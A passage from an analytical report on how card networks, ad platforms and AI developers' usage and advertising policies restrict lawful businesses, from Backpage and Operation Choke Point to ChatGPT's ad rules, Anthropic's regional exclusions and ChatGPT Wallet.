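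Visa and Mastercard had little to lose by giving in, and even a weak threat can succeed against a company in that position. Backpage's total revenue in 2014 was $135 million, while the two networks' combined net revenue was more than $22 billion. If they had kept 1 percent of everything Backpage earned, they would have made $1.35 million, or about half an hour of their combined revenue.

The court ordered Dart to stop threatening payment companies and to send Visa and Mastercard a copy of the order. It did not require either company to resume processing payments for Backpage. An AI company could therefore win a similar case and still be unable to accept card payments.

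### Operation Choke Point

Trump's 2025 debanking order criticises Operation Choke Point, a campaign that Justice Department lawyers proposed in November 2012 to catch fraudulent merchants by investigating the banks and processors that handled their money. The department issued 60 subpoenas between February and August 2013. Much of the controversy concerned a list of "high-risk" merchants that FDIC staff had published in 2011, which included gun and tobacco sellers as well as payday lenders.

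Official inquiries reached conflicting conclusions:

- The House Oversight Committee's *DOJ's Operation Choke Point Secretly Pressured Banks to Cut Ties* (2014) concluded that the campaign had forced banks to drop a wide variety of lawful merchants.
- The Justice Department's internal inquiry found no evidence that its lawyers had targeted lawful businesses, a department spokesman told American Banker in 2015.
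- The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015) called the FDIC's part in the campaign "inconsequential". Its auditors found no pressure over guns or tobacco in the banks they reviewed, but they did find that FDIC staff had discouraged banks from serving payday lenders.

The auditors also found that the FDIC had used aggressive tactics against loans secured on expected tax refunds, although these loans were not on the list. To build a case against one bank, the FDIC sent hundreds of examiners on unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states. All three FDIC-supervised banks that offered the loans had stopped by April 2012.

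The Justice Department announced the end of Operation Choke Point in August 2017 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2017). The extent of the pressure remains disputed. *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing "High-Risk List" Merchants* (Wainstein, 2020), written for the FDIC, found large gaps in an earlier audit. The auditors had collected more than 423,000 emails but searched them with Outlook's built-in tool. One regional director recalled a senior official telling directors to make banks stop serving payday lenders. The official denied it, and the auditors did not resolve the conflict. Examiners would have applied much of this pressure in conversation, and the FDIC kept few records of those conversations.

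Pressure over payday lending is well established. In a 2019 settlement, the FDIC acknowledged that "certain employees" had acted inconsistently with its policies on payday lenders. The evidence of pressure over guns and tobacco is much weaker.

The *Vullo* test would have been little help to payday lenders, because lending money is not speech. An AI company that sells stories or pictures has a better claim to First Amendment protection than one that uses AI to approve loans, even if officials put the same pressure on both companies' banks.

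### The letter from 47 attorneys general

On 22 August 2025, 47 State Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about AI-made intimate images of people who had not consented. They asked each company whether and how it withdraws payment services from sellers of these images and of the tools that make them. They also asked the companies to commit to doing more, and urged them to look for such sellers rather than wait for reports.

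The attorneys general did not cite any law requiring the companies to do this. They relied on the companies' own terms of service, which already prohibit some harmful uses. Any replies would have gone to the attorneys general, who did not ask the companies to publish them.

| | Sheriff Dart, 2015 | The attorneys general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the companies | Could refer them to other agencies | Can investigate and sue them under state law |
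| Request | End card payments on a named site | Describe current controls and promise to do more |
| Law cited against the companies | Federal money-laundering law | None |
| Deadline | One week to name a contact | None |
| Known reaction | Both networks left within days | No established link to any particular cut-off |

#### The case that it was persuasion

The attorneys general wrote that they "respectfully request" the companies' help and had "the utmost respect" for their First Amendment rights. They mentioned no penalty for refusing. Dart's office had boasted that his demand "compels" Visa and Mastercard to leave Backpage. By contrast, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Urges Tech Companies to Stop the Spread of Deepfake* (2025) said only that the coalition had "called on" companies to act.

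The letter was also public. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court was particularly concerned about private threats, because voters cannot hold officials to account for threats they never hear about. The attorneys general were also asking about material that is illegal in many states, so a seller of such images would struggle to argue that officials had suppressed protected speech.

#### The case that it was coercion

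The attorneys general of 44 states and three territories sent the payment companies' top lawyers a letter that was polite but hard to ignore. They warned the companies twice about being "complicit" and wrote that they "must be more aggressive" and should refuse sellers once they are "on notice" of a link to these images. In legal usage, "on notice" means that a company can no longer claim ignorance. The Supreme Court has made clear that a threat need not be explicit.

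The attorneys general's request also covers tools, and many image tools have lawful uses. The attorneys general said they were "glad to see" that some payment companies had already acted, and cited three news reports in a footnote, one of them about Civitai's loss of card payments. Civitai's processor had stopped serving the whole site, including customers who made landscape images. Praising that decision is uncomfortably close to Dart's demand that Visa and Mastercard stop handling payments for every advertisement on Backpage.

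The letter looks more like persuasion than coercion, because one footnote does not amount to a demand and the letter contains no deadline or legal threat. But the strongest evidence against Dart came from his staff's memo and follow-up emails, which Backpage could use because it had sued him. If officials privately told a processor that they would investigate it unless it dropped Civitai, a court could view the same letter as coercive.

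An AI company that lost its account after the letter would also have to link the loss to the attorneys general. Civitai could not, because its processor left three months before the letter.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Sites that host users' content must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for doing so. The Act places this duty on the sites rather than on the companies that process payments.

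The Take It Down Act gives a site 48 hours to remove an AI-made nude picture of a real person after that person reports it. The Act does not require the site's payment processor to do anything, even if members paid by card to see the picture. Payment Expert's *US Attorneys General press payments firms to act on AI image monetisation* confirms that the Act gives payment networks no specific duties.

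The same State Attorneys General (2025) mentioned the Act in a parallel letter to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about search results, but not in their letter to payment companies. They therefore could not threaten to enforce the Act against Visa if it refused, but they were also asking private companies to do something that Congress had not required.

A duty on hosting sites is also easier to apply precisely, because a host can delete a single picture, while a card network's main options are to make the site change its rules or to cut off its card payments.

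### Lawsuits by victims

Payment companies also risk lawsuits from people harmed by content on the sites they serve. The leading case is *Fleites v. MindGeek*. Serena Fleites says a boyfriend uploaded nude videos of her to Pornhub without her knowledge when she was a minor. In June 2021 she sued Visa and MindGeek, which then owned Pornhub. She and 33 other plaintiffs argue that Visa knowingly profited from such videos. US trafficking law lets victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they knew, or should have known, involved trafficking.

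The rulings on Visa have been mixed. In July 2022 Judge Cormac Carney allowed part of the case to proceed. He wrote that harm to victims was "entirely foreseeable" if Visa kept processing payments despite knowing what MindGeek sold, VICE reported. But he saw no basis for claiming that Visa took part directly in trafficking.

Another judge, Wesley Hsu, later dismissed all the claims against Visa, according to Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025). But on 9 July 2026 he let the trafficking claim and a claim under California's unfair competition law go ahead, and permanently dismissed the claim that Visa had conspired with MindGeek. None of these rulings decides whether Visa did anything wrong. Visa also faces 14 related cases, Payments Dive reports.

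Other financial companies may be in a safer position. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the investment firm Colbeck Capital Management and three related companies from the same lawsuit in its *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

A preliminary ruling can be enough to change a payment network's behaviour. Within a week of Carney's decision, and before any court had found Visa liable, Visa stopped processing payments for MindGeek's advertising business. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Visa's chief executive disagreed with the decision but said it had created "new uncertainty" about that business. Companies could no longer use Visa cards to buy advertising on MindGeek's sites, even if their products were lawful.

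The trafficking claim would not fit most disputes over AI images, because someone can make a fake nude from an ordinary photograph without trafficking anyone. California's unfair competition law is broader. Victims suing over AI images would still have to address what the payment company knew. The attorneys general's letter could help them, because it notified six companies that sellers of these images and tools were displaying the companies' logos.

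The *Vullo* test covers threats from officials, so it does not protect AI companies from pressure created by the risk of private lawsuits. If a network drops a lawful image site because it fears being sued by victims, the site has nobody to sue under the First Amendment.

### Campaign groups and shareholders

Campaigners have used the *Fleites* case to press the card networks further. Laila Mickelwait, who founded the Traffickinghub campaign against Pornhub, said the 2022 ruling had "opened the floodgates" to lawsuits by hundreds or thousands of victims, according to Fox Business' *Lawsuit accusing Pornhub parent Mindgeek of monetizing child pornography can move forward*. NCOSE, another campaign group, noted in *Visa Must Face Lawsuit from Sex Trafficking Survivor, Judge Rules* that Carney had not found Visa guilty, but said it hoped his ruling would make financial companies more accountable.

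Private campaigns can succeed where ordinary complaints fail. Visa and Mastercard did not act on citizens' complaints about Backpage, but they suspended payments to Pornhub soon after a December 2020 *New York Times* article about Fleites. The article caused a public scandal and presented evidence of serious crimes. Collective Shout's campaign over games on Steam and itch.io shows that the same tactic can also affect lawful fiction.

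Shareholders have had less success. Bowyer Research, a shareholder advocacy group, submitted the proposal on deepfakes at Visa's January 2026 meeting for the Oklahoma Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Visa Inc*. The proposal sought only a report, which could omit confidential information, and would not have required Visa to drop any merchant.

Supporters could argue that Visa already decides which merchants may use its network and should explain how. But Payment Expert points out that publishing such a report could imply that Visa accepts responsibility for monitoring what people buy. Other payment companies might then face pressure to do the same.

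Boardroom Alpha reported about 1.3 billion votes in one director's election at the same meeting. If turnout on the proposal was similar, the 8.09 percent support that PRI recorded came from roughly 105 million shares. That is far more than one state trust is likely to own, but the board could still safely ignore the result.

A state treasurer presented the proposal, but he was asking other shareholders for their votes, and Visa's open opposition suggests that it did not feel threatened.

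## Advertising networks and the promotion of AI services

A business that cannot advertise can still sell to anyone who finds it. Suppose an AI image service has 1,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month. Each month a tenth of them leave and 100 new ones join, 60 of them through advertisements. If its card processor drops the service, its $20,000 in monthly revenue stops almost at once. If Google and Meta refuse its advertisements instead, 40 people a month still join. The service would have about 570 subscribers after a year and eventually level off at 400.

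Some AI businesses depend heavily on advertising. Journalists reported in January 2025 that one app for making sexual images of real people got 90 percent of its traffic from Meta's platforms, according to KVIA. But people can still find such tools if advertising networks refuse their ads. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found links to 54 of them in Reddit posts from the second half of 2025.

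For a site that depends on advertising, being refused by an ad network is more like losing a card processor. A free gallery of AI pictures, for example, may have no income except from ads that Google places on its pages. In 2024 Google updated its rules on synthetic sexual content for Ad Manager, AdSense and AdMob, the products that such sites and apps use (PPC Land, *Google updates policies to address synthetic sexually explicit content*). A gallery that breaks those rules could lose all its income even if its visitors stay.

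### How an advertisement is reviewed

Advertising networks sort products into those that nobody may advertise, those they allow only with permission or under other conditions, and the rest. Meta's system checks an ad's images, text and targeting, and the page it links to, before the ad runs. The check is mostly automated and usually takes less than 24 hours, according to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. Google trains its screening software on human reviewers' decisions and sends many of the more complex or severe cases to specialists.

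If Meta rejects an ad, the advertiser can edit it or request another review. Meta can also review an approved ad again at any time, and it can restrict the advertiser's whole account.

An advertiser is in a better position than a merchant who loses card payments, because it deals directly with the company that wrote the rule and can appeal to that company. Google also promises information about each decision, which merchants often don't get from payment companies.

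Ad review can miss what an AI tool is able to do, as can the website scans that monitoring firms run for acquirers. In 2026, some ads for undressing apps carried the line "Create a video with any face", which a harmless party app could also use.

### Google's and Meta's rules on AI services

Google bans the promotion of synthetic content altered or generated "to be sexually explicit or contain nudity". It began enforcing the ban on 30 May 2024, according to its *Update to Inappropriate Content Policy (May 2024)*. All of Google's examples concern deepfake pornography, but the rule does not mention consent or real people. Read literally, it also covers a site that makes nude pictures of invented adults.

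The penalties differ greatly by category. Google treats a breach of the synthetic content rule as egregious. Its *Sexually explicit content* policy provides for suspension without warning and a permanent ban, which Google lifts only in "compelling circumstances". Ordinary nudity falls under the *Sexual content* policy, which gives advertisers at least seven days' warning before a suspension. A company selling AI-made nudes could therefore lose its account without warning, while a photographer selling similar pictures can advertise on Google Search, though not on YouTube, and not in Germany or India.

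Meta bans ads for apps that make intimate images without consent, and its ban on nudity in ads covers digital images as well as photographs. It also rejects ads for "AI kissing" apps, which make fake videos of people kissing. Meta's *Adult Sexual Solicitation and Sexually Explicit Language* standard bars advertisers from offering pornography but allows ads aimed at adults to link to adult subscription websites. A human performer can therefore promote her subscription page if the ad itself is tame. An AI pornography site could do the same only if Meta counts it as a subscription website rather than as pornography.

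AI companions fit poorly into existing ad categories. Meta's *Dating Ads* standard requires written permission for dating services and forbids ads for "connections with fictitious groups or individuals". Meta presumably wrote this to stop fake profiles, but the wording also describes an AI girlfriend. Meta also allows ads for games and entertainment about relationships, and a companion service could argue that it falls into that category.

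Google has required certification for dating and companionship ads since March 2025. Google's *New Dating and Companionship Ads policy and advertiser certification program (March 2025)* (2024) limits ads for chat apps with nudity or sexually suggestive content and prohibits ads for "compensated companionship". Applied literally, that prohibition would exclude every companion app with a subscription, which Google probably did not intend. Google also bars dating services that use chatbots or AI-generated profiles without clear disclosure, according to PPC Land's *Google reduces geographical restrictions for dating ads*, but an app that openly sells an artificial companion does not deceive anyone in that way.

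### Meta's lawsuit and the ads that followed

In June 2025 Meta announced that it was suing a Hong Kong developer over ads for apps that undress people in photographs. The complaint alleges that the developer ran more than 87,000 ads and created at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages to get past Meta's review, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. Meta also promised technology to recognise such ads even when they contained no nudity, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Meta Pledges Action After Hundreds of Nudifying App Ads Exposed*.

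Researchers and journalists have continued to count the ads since then. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* covers the months before and after the announcement, and its *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* covers 2026. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (2026) focuses on one advertising agency in China.

| Who counted | Period | Ads for undressing tools |
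|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Before June 2025 | More than 10,000 |
| Indicator and the American Sunlight Project | The first months after the announcement | More than 4,000 |
| Tech Transparency Project | April to June 2026 | More than 7,600, from one agency |
| Indicator | From February 2026 | At least 11,336 |

These counts are minimums. If Meta's allegation is right, a single developer placed more than eight times as many ads as Indicator had found from all sources by June 2025. The two counts for 2026 also seem to overlap very little, because Indicator could connect only about 40 of the ads it found to the agency that the Tech Transparency Project studied.

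Meta's failure rate can't be calculated from any of these counts, because nobody outside the company knows how many such ads it blocked before they ran. But Indicator found that 5,909 of the 11,336 ads, or 52 percent, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. That is hard to excuse, however many other ads Meta blocked. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of the 11,336 ads, but by then the ads had reached millions of people. Meta told Indicator that criminals were changing their tactics to evade its review.

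#### The agency in Beijing

Chinese companies generally have to advertise on Facebook and Instagram through one of 11 agencies that Meta has authorised. The Tech Transparency Project used disclosures required by EU law to trace 210 Facebook pages to one of these agencies, GatherOne. Those pages ran 30,800 ads for face-swap and other AI apps. The researchers confirmed that the apps in about a quarter of the ads could make sexual images of women. The true share may be higher, because they tested only free features and could not examine apps that had left the app stores.

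Meta removed ads from 179 of the 210 pages, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising afterwards. Meta took down one ad for breaking its policy on child sexual exploitation, then let the same page run another 340 ads. Google's written policy, by contrast, provides for a permanent ban after a single egregious breach, but it does not show how often Google imposes that ban.

Money may explain some of this patience. *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (Purnell, 2026) puts Meta's 2024 sales in China at $18.4 billion, or 11 percent of its revenue. Reuters reported that, according to internal documents, about 19 percent of the China sales came from scams, pornography and other banned ads, which would be roughly $3.5 billion. It also reported that Meta did not act immediately when its software flagged ads from the authorised agencies. Meta disputed the report's accuracy.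 An agency that places 30,000 ads a month is worth much more to Meta than a start-up with one rejected ad, just as a large merchant is worth more to an acquirer than a small one.

GatherOne told Purnell that it complies with Meta's policies and does not tolerate non-consensual explicit material. After the report, it stopped opening advertising accounts for undressing, face-swap and AI girlfriend services. Of these, only the undressing services exist mainly to make abusive images. A face-swap app that puts customers into film scenes, or a companion app with invented characters, now has to find another agency because of what other services in its category did.

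In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported hundreds of ads on Facebook and Instagram that contained images of child sexual abuse, some made from photographs of real children. Meta's Chinese advertising partners had placed several of the ads.

### Lawful ads that the same checks reject

A network can let thousands of illegal ads through and still reject many lawful ones. Suppose it screens a million ads, of which 1,000 promote undressing tools. If its software catches 95 percent of those and wrongly rejects 0.5 percent of the others, it misses 50 illegal ads and rejects 4,995 lawful ones, more than five for every illegal ad it catches. Stricter settings would miss fewer illegal ads but reject more lawful ones. A good appeal process can restore lawful ads without letting the illegal ones back in, if small advertisers have time to use it.

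Software that looks for nudity and sexual language is more likely to mistakenly block an ad for a contraception app than one for accounting software. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* standard makes some allowance for this. For example, an AI tool that teaches breast self-examination may show a nipple in its ads if the ads target only adults.

Other rejections would follow from the rules even if the software made no mistakes. Meta forbids ads that discuss "sexual practices or experiences, even without sexual solicitation" and ads that imply something about a viewer's health or sexual practices. A company advertising a chatbot that gives advice about pain during sex would struggle to describe it without breaking one of these rules. An appeal would not help, because the reviewer would be applying the rule correctly.

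Outsiders can study the ads that a network wrongly accepted much more easily than those it wrongly refused. Meta's public Ad Library shows ads that have run, so journalists can search it for undressing tools, but only Meta and the advertiser have a record of an ad rejected before it ran. Illegal ads are also more likely to make the news than rejected ads for products such as contraception, so public criticism tends to push Meta towards stricter screening.

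### Earning money from AI-made content

Some platforms let people publish AI-made work but restrict what they can earn from it. These restrictions directly affect writers, artists and musicians, and make AI tools less useful to people who create for a living.

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected policy pages from 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Six platforms restricted earnings from AI-made content. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit prohibited such earnings altogether, while DeviantArt, Patreon and SoundCloud limited them. Most of the six are sites for creative work, and they usually cited quality, originality and ownership rather than harm.

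The other restrictions are milder but can still cost creators money. DeviantArt lets artists sell AI-made pictures if they label them, and it may refund the buyers of unlabelled ones. SoundCloud said it could approve AI-made music for distribution or payment only if the musician had used one of its partners' tools. This gives musicians who want to be paid a reason to choose a partner's software over a competitor's, even if the competitor has licensed all its training music.

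These rules depend on what counts as AI-made, which the platforms define differently. Pixiv applies the term to work in which AI did all or most of the production. Medium requires disclosure of AI-generated text but exempts help with grammar, spelling, outlines and fact-checking. A novelist who drafts a chapter herself and has AI rewrite half of it could reasonably be unsure whether either policy covers it.

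Violations are also hard to detect, particularly in text. Only Medium and SoundCloud explained how they find content that breaks their earnings rules. Medium combines software with human review, but Gao and colleagues warn that methods for detecting AI writing remain unreliable. If such a system wrongly flagged 1 percent of 10,000 human writers, 100 of them could lose income.

Gao and colleagues found no platform that offered an appeal against these decisions. Medium says that removal from its payment programme for putting AI writing behind a paywall is final. The other platforms may have appeal procedures that their pages on AI did not mention, and any of them may have changed its rules since mid-2025. Still, a creator accused of using AI appears to have fewer published rights than a company whose ad Google has rejected.

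### Advertising inside ChatGPT

AI assistants have begun to carry ads themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first published advertising rules in March 2026 and last revised them on 20 November. Google and Meta broadly accept lawful products unless a rule restricts them. OpenAI's *Ad policies* instead allow ads in ChatGPT mainly for household goods, local services, travel, entertainment, education and digital products, and restrict or exclude everything else for now.

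| Lawful sector | Google | Meta | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | With certification | With written permission, to adults | Excluded |
| Gambling | With certification, in approved countries | With written permission, to adults | Excluded |
| Alcohol | In listed countries, not to minors | To adults, where local law allows | Excluded |
| Political campaigns | Under local election law | After authorisation | Excluded |
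| Loans and insurance | Under local financial rules | To adults, with verification in some cases | Case by case, mainly in the US |
| Tobacco | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

OpenAI also excludes adult companion apps, sexual health products, cannabis and all government advertising, even public service announcements. A health department could not use ChatGPT ads to promote free vaccinations. OpenAI restricts sexual health products more than Google does, since Google's rules allow even sex toys to appear in some search results. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* apply similar limits to adult products and gambling in the company's shopping features.

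Even after it accepts an advertiser, OpenAI limits which conversations may carry ads. It keeps ads out of conversations about politics, sexual content, and users' own health problems or financial hardship. An approved hospital can therefore advertise in ChatGPT, but not to someone who has just described her symptoms. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI partly relaxed these limits in April 2026, when it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations that seek medical, legal or financial advice.

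Caution is reasonable in a new kind of advertising. People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine, and a lender's ad beside a conversation about debt could do real damage. OpenAI also says it expects to admit more sectors as its review systems improve. But these risks explain the limits on where ads appear better than they explain the exclusion of whole sectors, since OpenAI could accept a brewery as an advertiser and still keep its ads out of conversations about addiction.

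Since September 2026, OpenAI has stated that it may decline ads that conflict with its "business interests, or competitive position". It can therefore reject a start-up's ads for a rival chatbot because the start-up is a competitor, even though ChatGPT accepts ads for digital products. Google and Meta have a similar conflict of interest, because both sell advertising to companies whose AI products compete with their own.

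## Lawful businesses kept out of AI products

AI developers are intermediaries too. A bookmaker that wants an AI helpdesk, or a publisher that wants ChatGPT to recommend its novels, depends on the developer's usage policy, which sets out who may use the models and for what.

A limit on use forbids a task to everyone, while a limit on users excludes customers because of their sector, owner or country, whatever they want to do. If a gun maker mainly needs help with payroll, a ban on designing rifles with a model would affect it little, but a ban on gun makers would stop it from using the model at all.

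### Six lawful sectors under three usage policies

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, with Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Google's policy covers only the Google products that refer to it.

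| Sector | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult services | Bans "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", but has no general ban on explicit material for adults | Bans depicting sex acts and "erotic chats" | Bans content "created for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification" |
| Gambling | Bans "real money gambling" | No clause | No clause |
| Lending | Requires human review of high-stakes actions in "financial activities and credit" | Requires human review and disclosure; bans "predatory lending" | Requires human supervision of harmful automated decisions in finance |
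| Weapons | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Bans designing, producing or testing weapons, but bans selling them only if the sale is illegal | No separate clause |
| Cannabis | Bans "illicit activities, goods, or services" | Bans "illegally" producing or selling controlled substances | Bans facilitating illegal activity, such as access to "illegal or regulated substances" |
| Political campaigning | Bans "political campaigning" and "lobbying" | Bans deception, such as fake statements by candidates | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive |

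Every entry in the table is a limit on use. Anthropic now states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". ConductAtlas lists this wording among the November changes. The wording helps a company whose main product breaks no rule. A start-up that sells only an erotic chatbot gains little from it, because the company may use Claude, Anthropic's model, for bookkeeping but not for the chatbot.

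OpenAI's short clause on gambling leaves some uses unclear. A casino that lets ChatGPT take bets is clearly using it for gambling, and one that uses it to plan staff shifts is not. A tipster who uses it to predict football results might or might not be breaking the rule. Anthropic and Google have no gambling clause, so the tipster could use their models as long as the business is legal and honest.

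The weapons clauses treat makers and sellers differently. A licensed factory may not use Claude to design a hunting rifle, even a legal one, but a licensed gun shop may use Claude to write its catalogue, because Anthropic's ban on weapons sales covers only illegal ones. OpenAI's ban on "procurement" might stop the same shop from using ChatGPT to help a customer choose a gun.

Lenders may use all three developers' models if a person supervises the important decisions. This supervision can be expensive. If a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and a reviewer spends six minutes on each, the reviews take 1,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than six employees. Anthropic waives review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but it doesn't list loan approvals among the exceptions. That is sensible, because a loan the borrower can't repay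 harms her. But Anthropic doesn't define predatory lending, so a payday lender that charges a high but legal rate can't know in advance whether its loans count as predatory.

How the cannabis rules apply depends on which laws count. A dispensary in Colorado that follows state law still breaks federal law. Anthropic refers to laws "in your jurisdiction", which in Colorado would include both. A licensed shop in Canada, where cannabis is legal nationally, should not face this conflict.

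OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules on political uses. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Under that definition, a council candidate who used ChatGPT to write 10,000 tailored leaflets would be campaigning, even if every word were true, but one who used it to plan her budget would not. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that Anthropic replaced its blanket ban on political content in 2025 with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses. OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a leaflet is honest, but it also blocks honest campaigns.

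The policies do not show how strictly the companies apply them. Anthropic may warn a customer, or slow, suspend or terminate its access. Its automatic safeguards can also block a harmless answer, and Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself mean the customer broke a rule. It lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but mentions no such programme for sex education, where a filter could easily block a lesson as pornography. OpenAI allows appeals against its enforcement decisions, so a misclassified business can ask for a review.

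### Excluded owners, countries and rivals

Anthropic's clearest limit on users concerns ownership. Its terms already barred use of its services in certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries still got access through subsidiaries elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) announced that Anthropic would also exclude organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from those countries, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

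Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to count indirect stakes toward the threshold. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Dutch games studio. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36 percent of the studio, but it controls the studio through the holding company. The studio could be excluded even if the stakes are multiplied, because the announcement gives majority ownership as only one example of control.

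Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can force companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. It also fears that these companies will use Claude's output to train rival models (distillation). These are reasons to restrict users rather than uses, because Anthropic cannot see what a parent company does with the output. They apply strongly to a subsidiary that builds AI models, but only weakly to a games studio that translates dialogue. Anthropic also has a commercial motive, since it listed competition with American and allied technology companies among its concerns.

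Anthropic's customers must also apply the exclusion. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the list of supported regions part of its business contracts, and its usage policy forbids customers from giving excluded parties access. A Berlin software firm that sold a Claude-based translation tool to the games studio could therefore lose its own account.

OpenAI enforces a geographical limit partly by requiring customers' cards to come from banks in supported countries, according to its *Why was my credit card declined*. A developer who has moved to France, a supported country, but still uses a card from an unsupported one would fail this check. OpenAI also refuses prepaid cards for credits on its API, the interface through which software calls its models. A company that has lost its bank account and relies on prepaid cards can't buy those credits, whatever its line of business.

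AI companies are among the lawful businesses that face restrictions. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models or their output to help train models intended as substitutes for its own. The ban covers text, labels and scores used in training, as well as the selection of training data. A start-up may use ChatGPT to build its website or test its own competing chatbot, but it may not train that chatbot on ChatGPT's scores. The rule limits how customers use the models, but it affects almost only OpenAI's rivals.

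Since November, OpenAI has also required prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. OpenRouter, which Stripe agreed to buy, provides such access. An ordinary app that uses an OpenAI model does not need this approval.

AI companies can also approve exceptions to their limits. OpenAI may exempt chosen partners from its rules, and it reviews national security and law enforcement uses before allowing them. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. An army could therefore negotiate permission for something a private gun maker may not do, although OpenAI's policy doesn't prevent the gun maker from asking.

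Governments can also impose limits on users. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a US export-control directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that called the models and consider disabling or rerouting it. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The suspension interrupted businesses that had built products on Fable 5 just as gatekeeping would have, but it falls outside the earlier definition of gatekeeping because Anthropic was following a government's decision.

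### What ChatGPT can buy now

OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles shopping twice in 2026. Instant Checkout let customers complete a purchase inside the chat. In *OpenAI’s agentic commerce shift*, written for the payment company Checkout.com, Josef (2026) explained that by April OpenAI was moving from this to checkouts that merchants control. On 11 November, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* that OpenAI had ended the initiative and was concentrating on helping users find companies and products.

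Two days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, pay on merchants' own websites. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, but very few can use the wallet yet because it is open only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible US-issued cards. It works through OpenAI's agents called dots.

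*ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how an agent makes a purchase. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. The card network then creates a token, a stand-in for her card number that has a separate expiry date and security code. The agent pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card. Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real number.

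The design keeps the existing chain of payment companies. The merchant still needs an acquirer, and the card network now also issues the token. OpenAI is working with Stripe, Adyen and Checkout.com so that their systems recognise legitimate purchases by agents. OpenAI takes no cut of sales for now, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

Some merchants refuse to sell to AI agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block them from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. Other shops may block them by accident, because their security software treats any automated visitor as an attack. In each case the merchant is restricting the AI product, and the customer can still make the purchase herself.

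### One erotic novel, from the law to the card

Suppose a small publisher in Oregon sells erotic novels to adults for $10 each. Human authors wrote the books, and every character is an adult. The publisher wants ChatGPT users to find the novels and buy them.

US law is the easiest part, because the books are lawful unless a court finds one obscene under the *Miller* test.

OpenAI's usage policy bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises minors, but has no clause against explicit fiction about consenting adults. The publisher may therefore also use OpenAI's models to edit a chapter, although a model might still decline to help with a particular scene.

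The publisher would have difficulty getting into the shopping feature. OpenAI's separate rules for merchants there, last updated on 29 September, exclude explicit sexual content and sites "whose primary purpose is sexual arousal". These rules would give OpenAI a strong case for refusing the publisher's listings. OpenAI could also refuse them without relying on those exclusions, because it reserves the right to restrict any merchant "for any reason". Its *Merchant feed terms of service* add that it has no obligation to display what a merchant submits.

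Even if OpenAI dropped that rule, the publisher would need a payment processor, and Stripe refuses sellers of explicit material, including text. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, the technical standard that OpenAI and Stripe developed for purchases in ChatGPT, doesn't remove the need for a processor. According to its *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI is not the seller, and each merchant uses its own processor. The processor receives the buyer's card details and returns a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry date. Without a processor, a shop can't get that token or collect the money.

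The card networks' rules do not necessarily prevent the sale, so the publisher could apply to a processor that accepts adult merchants. The acquirer might class the books as adult content, which would bring registration and a surcharge, and it would have to check the stories for banned themes. If the acquirer agreed, the publisher could sell its novels by card on its own website while OpenAI still kept them out of ChatGPT's shopping results.

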